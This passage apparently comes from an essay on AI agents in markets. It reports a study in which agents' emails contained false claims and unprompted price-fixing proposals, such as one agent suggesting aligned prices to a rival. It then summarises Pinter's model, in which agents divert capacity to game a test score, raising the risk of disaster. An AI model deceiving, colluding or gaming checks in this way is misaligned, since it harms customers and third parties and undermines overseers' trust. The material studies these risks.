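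The researchers classified 12.6% of the 2,583 emails as misaligned. About 65% of those contained false factual claims, and about 21%, or roughly one in 40 of all emails, involved collusion. In one of these, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to a competitor running on Gemini 3 Pro that they align their prices for snacks and water. Two other AI judges put the overall rate of misaligned emails at 11.5% and 10.4%, so the rate doesn't depend much on the judge.

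Many of the false claims may have been careless mistakes. The agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their bank records. The researchers had summaries of the agent's reasoning for 131 emails with false claims, and the main judge found no clear intent to deceive in any of them, although such summaries can leave a lot out. Intent was clearer in the emails about collusion. The study shows that agents try to collude without being told to, but not how much this cost customers, because it counted a proposal to fix prices as misaligned whether or not anyone acted on it.

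The agents' behaviour also depended on their circumstances. If a competitor had sent an agent a misaligned email among its last five, the odds that the agent's next email to that competitor was misaligned were 1.65 times as high. Low stock raised the odds by a factor of 1.58, but this effect was weaker and not statistically clear under the other two judges' classifications.

This makes it harder for a user to evaluate a model in advance, even if its weights never change. An AI that gives honest advice during a trial might behave differently when its owner is short of stock or a rival has just deceived it. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that agents with lasting memories may require a theory in which providers don't commit to fixed behaviour.

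### Harm to other people

The theorems' guarantees cover only users. An AI that serves its user perfectly might still harm others, and the user may have no reason to object. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements writing in a personal capacity, models an economy in which such harm matters.

Firms in the model give computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent values its firm's profit but also a score the firm doesn't care about, such as one earned by passing a test without doing the intended work, so it uses some of the capacity to raise that score.

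Market prices limit this diversion. When agents divert more, firms need fewer workers, so wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to do more of it.

But diversion also increases the risk of a disaster that affects all firms. If X is the total amount diverted, the probability of a disaster is

**q = 1 − e^(−ξX)**

where ξ measures how quickly the risk grows. A disaster destroys profits but doesn't affect the agents' scores. As the risk rises, honest work therefore becomes less attractive to the agents, and they divert even more.

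The same economy can then settle at very different levels of diversion. In one illustration with ξ = 5, agents might divert 3% of capacity or 87%. The probability of a disaster is about 14% in the first case and 99% in the second. Each firm considers its own exposure to disaster but ignores how its AI adds to everyone else's risk, so firms may invest too much in AI. Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking what the agents do can make people better off.

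The illustration uses parameters chosen to show that both results are possible. Pinter asked leading AI models for more plausible values, and their central estimates gave a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion. This is only weak reassurance, because the estimates don't come from data on how often agents misbehave.

The model challenges the assumption that an AI's effects on its user and its provider are the only ones that matter. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because firms in this economy don't choose among rival AI systems. For example, the doctor's AI might help her patients by recommending antibiotics freely, while adding to drug resistance that harms everyone else. A perfect fit to her utility function wouldn't prevent this if she cared only about her own patients, and competition would give providers a reason to offer the advice she wanted.
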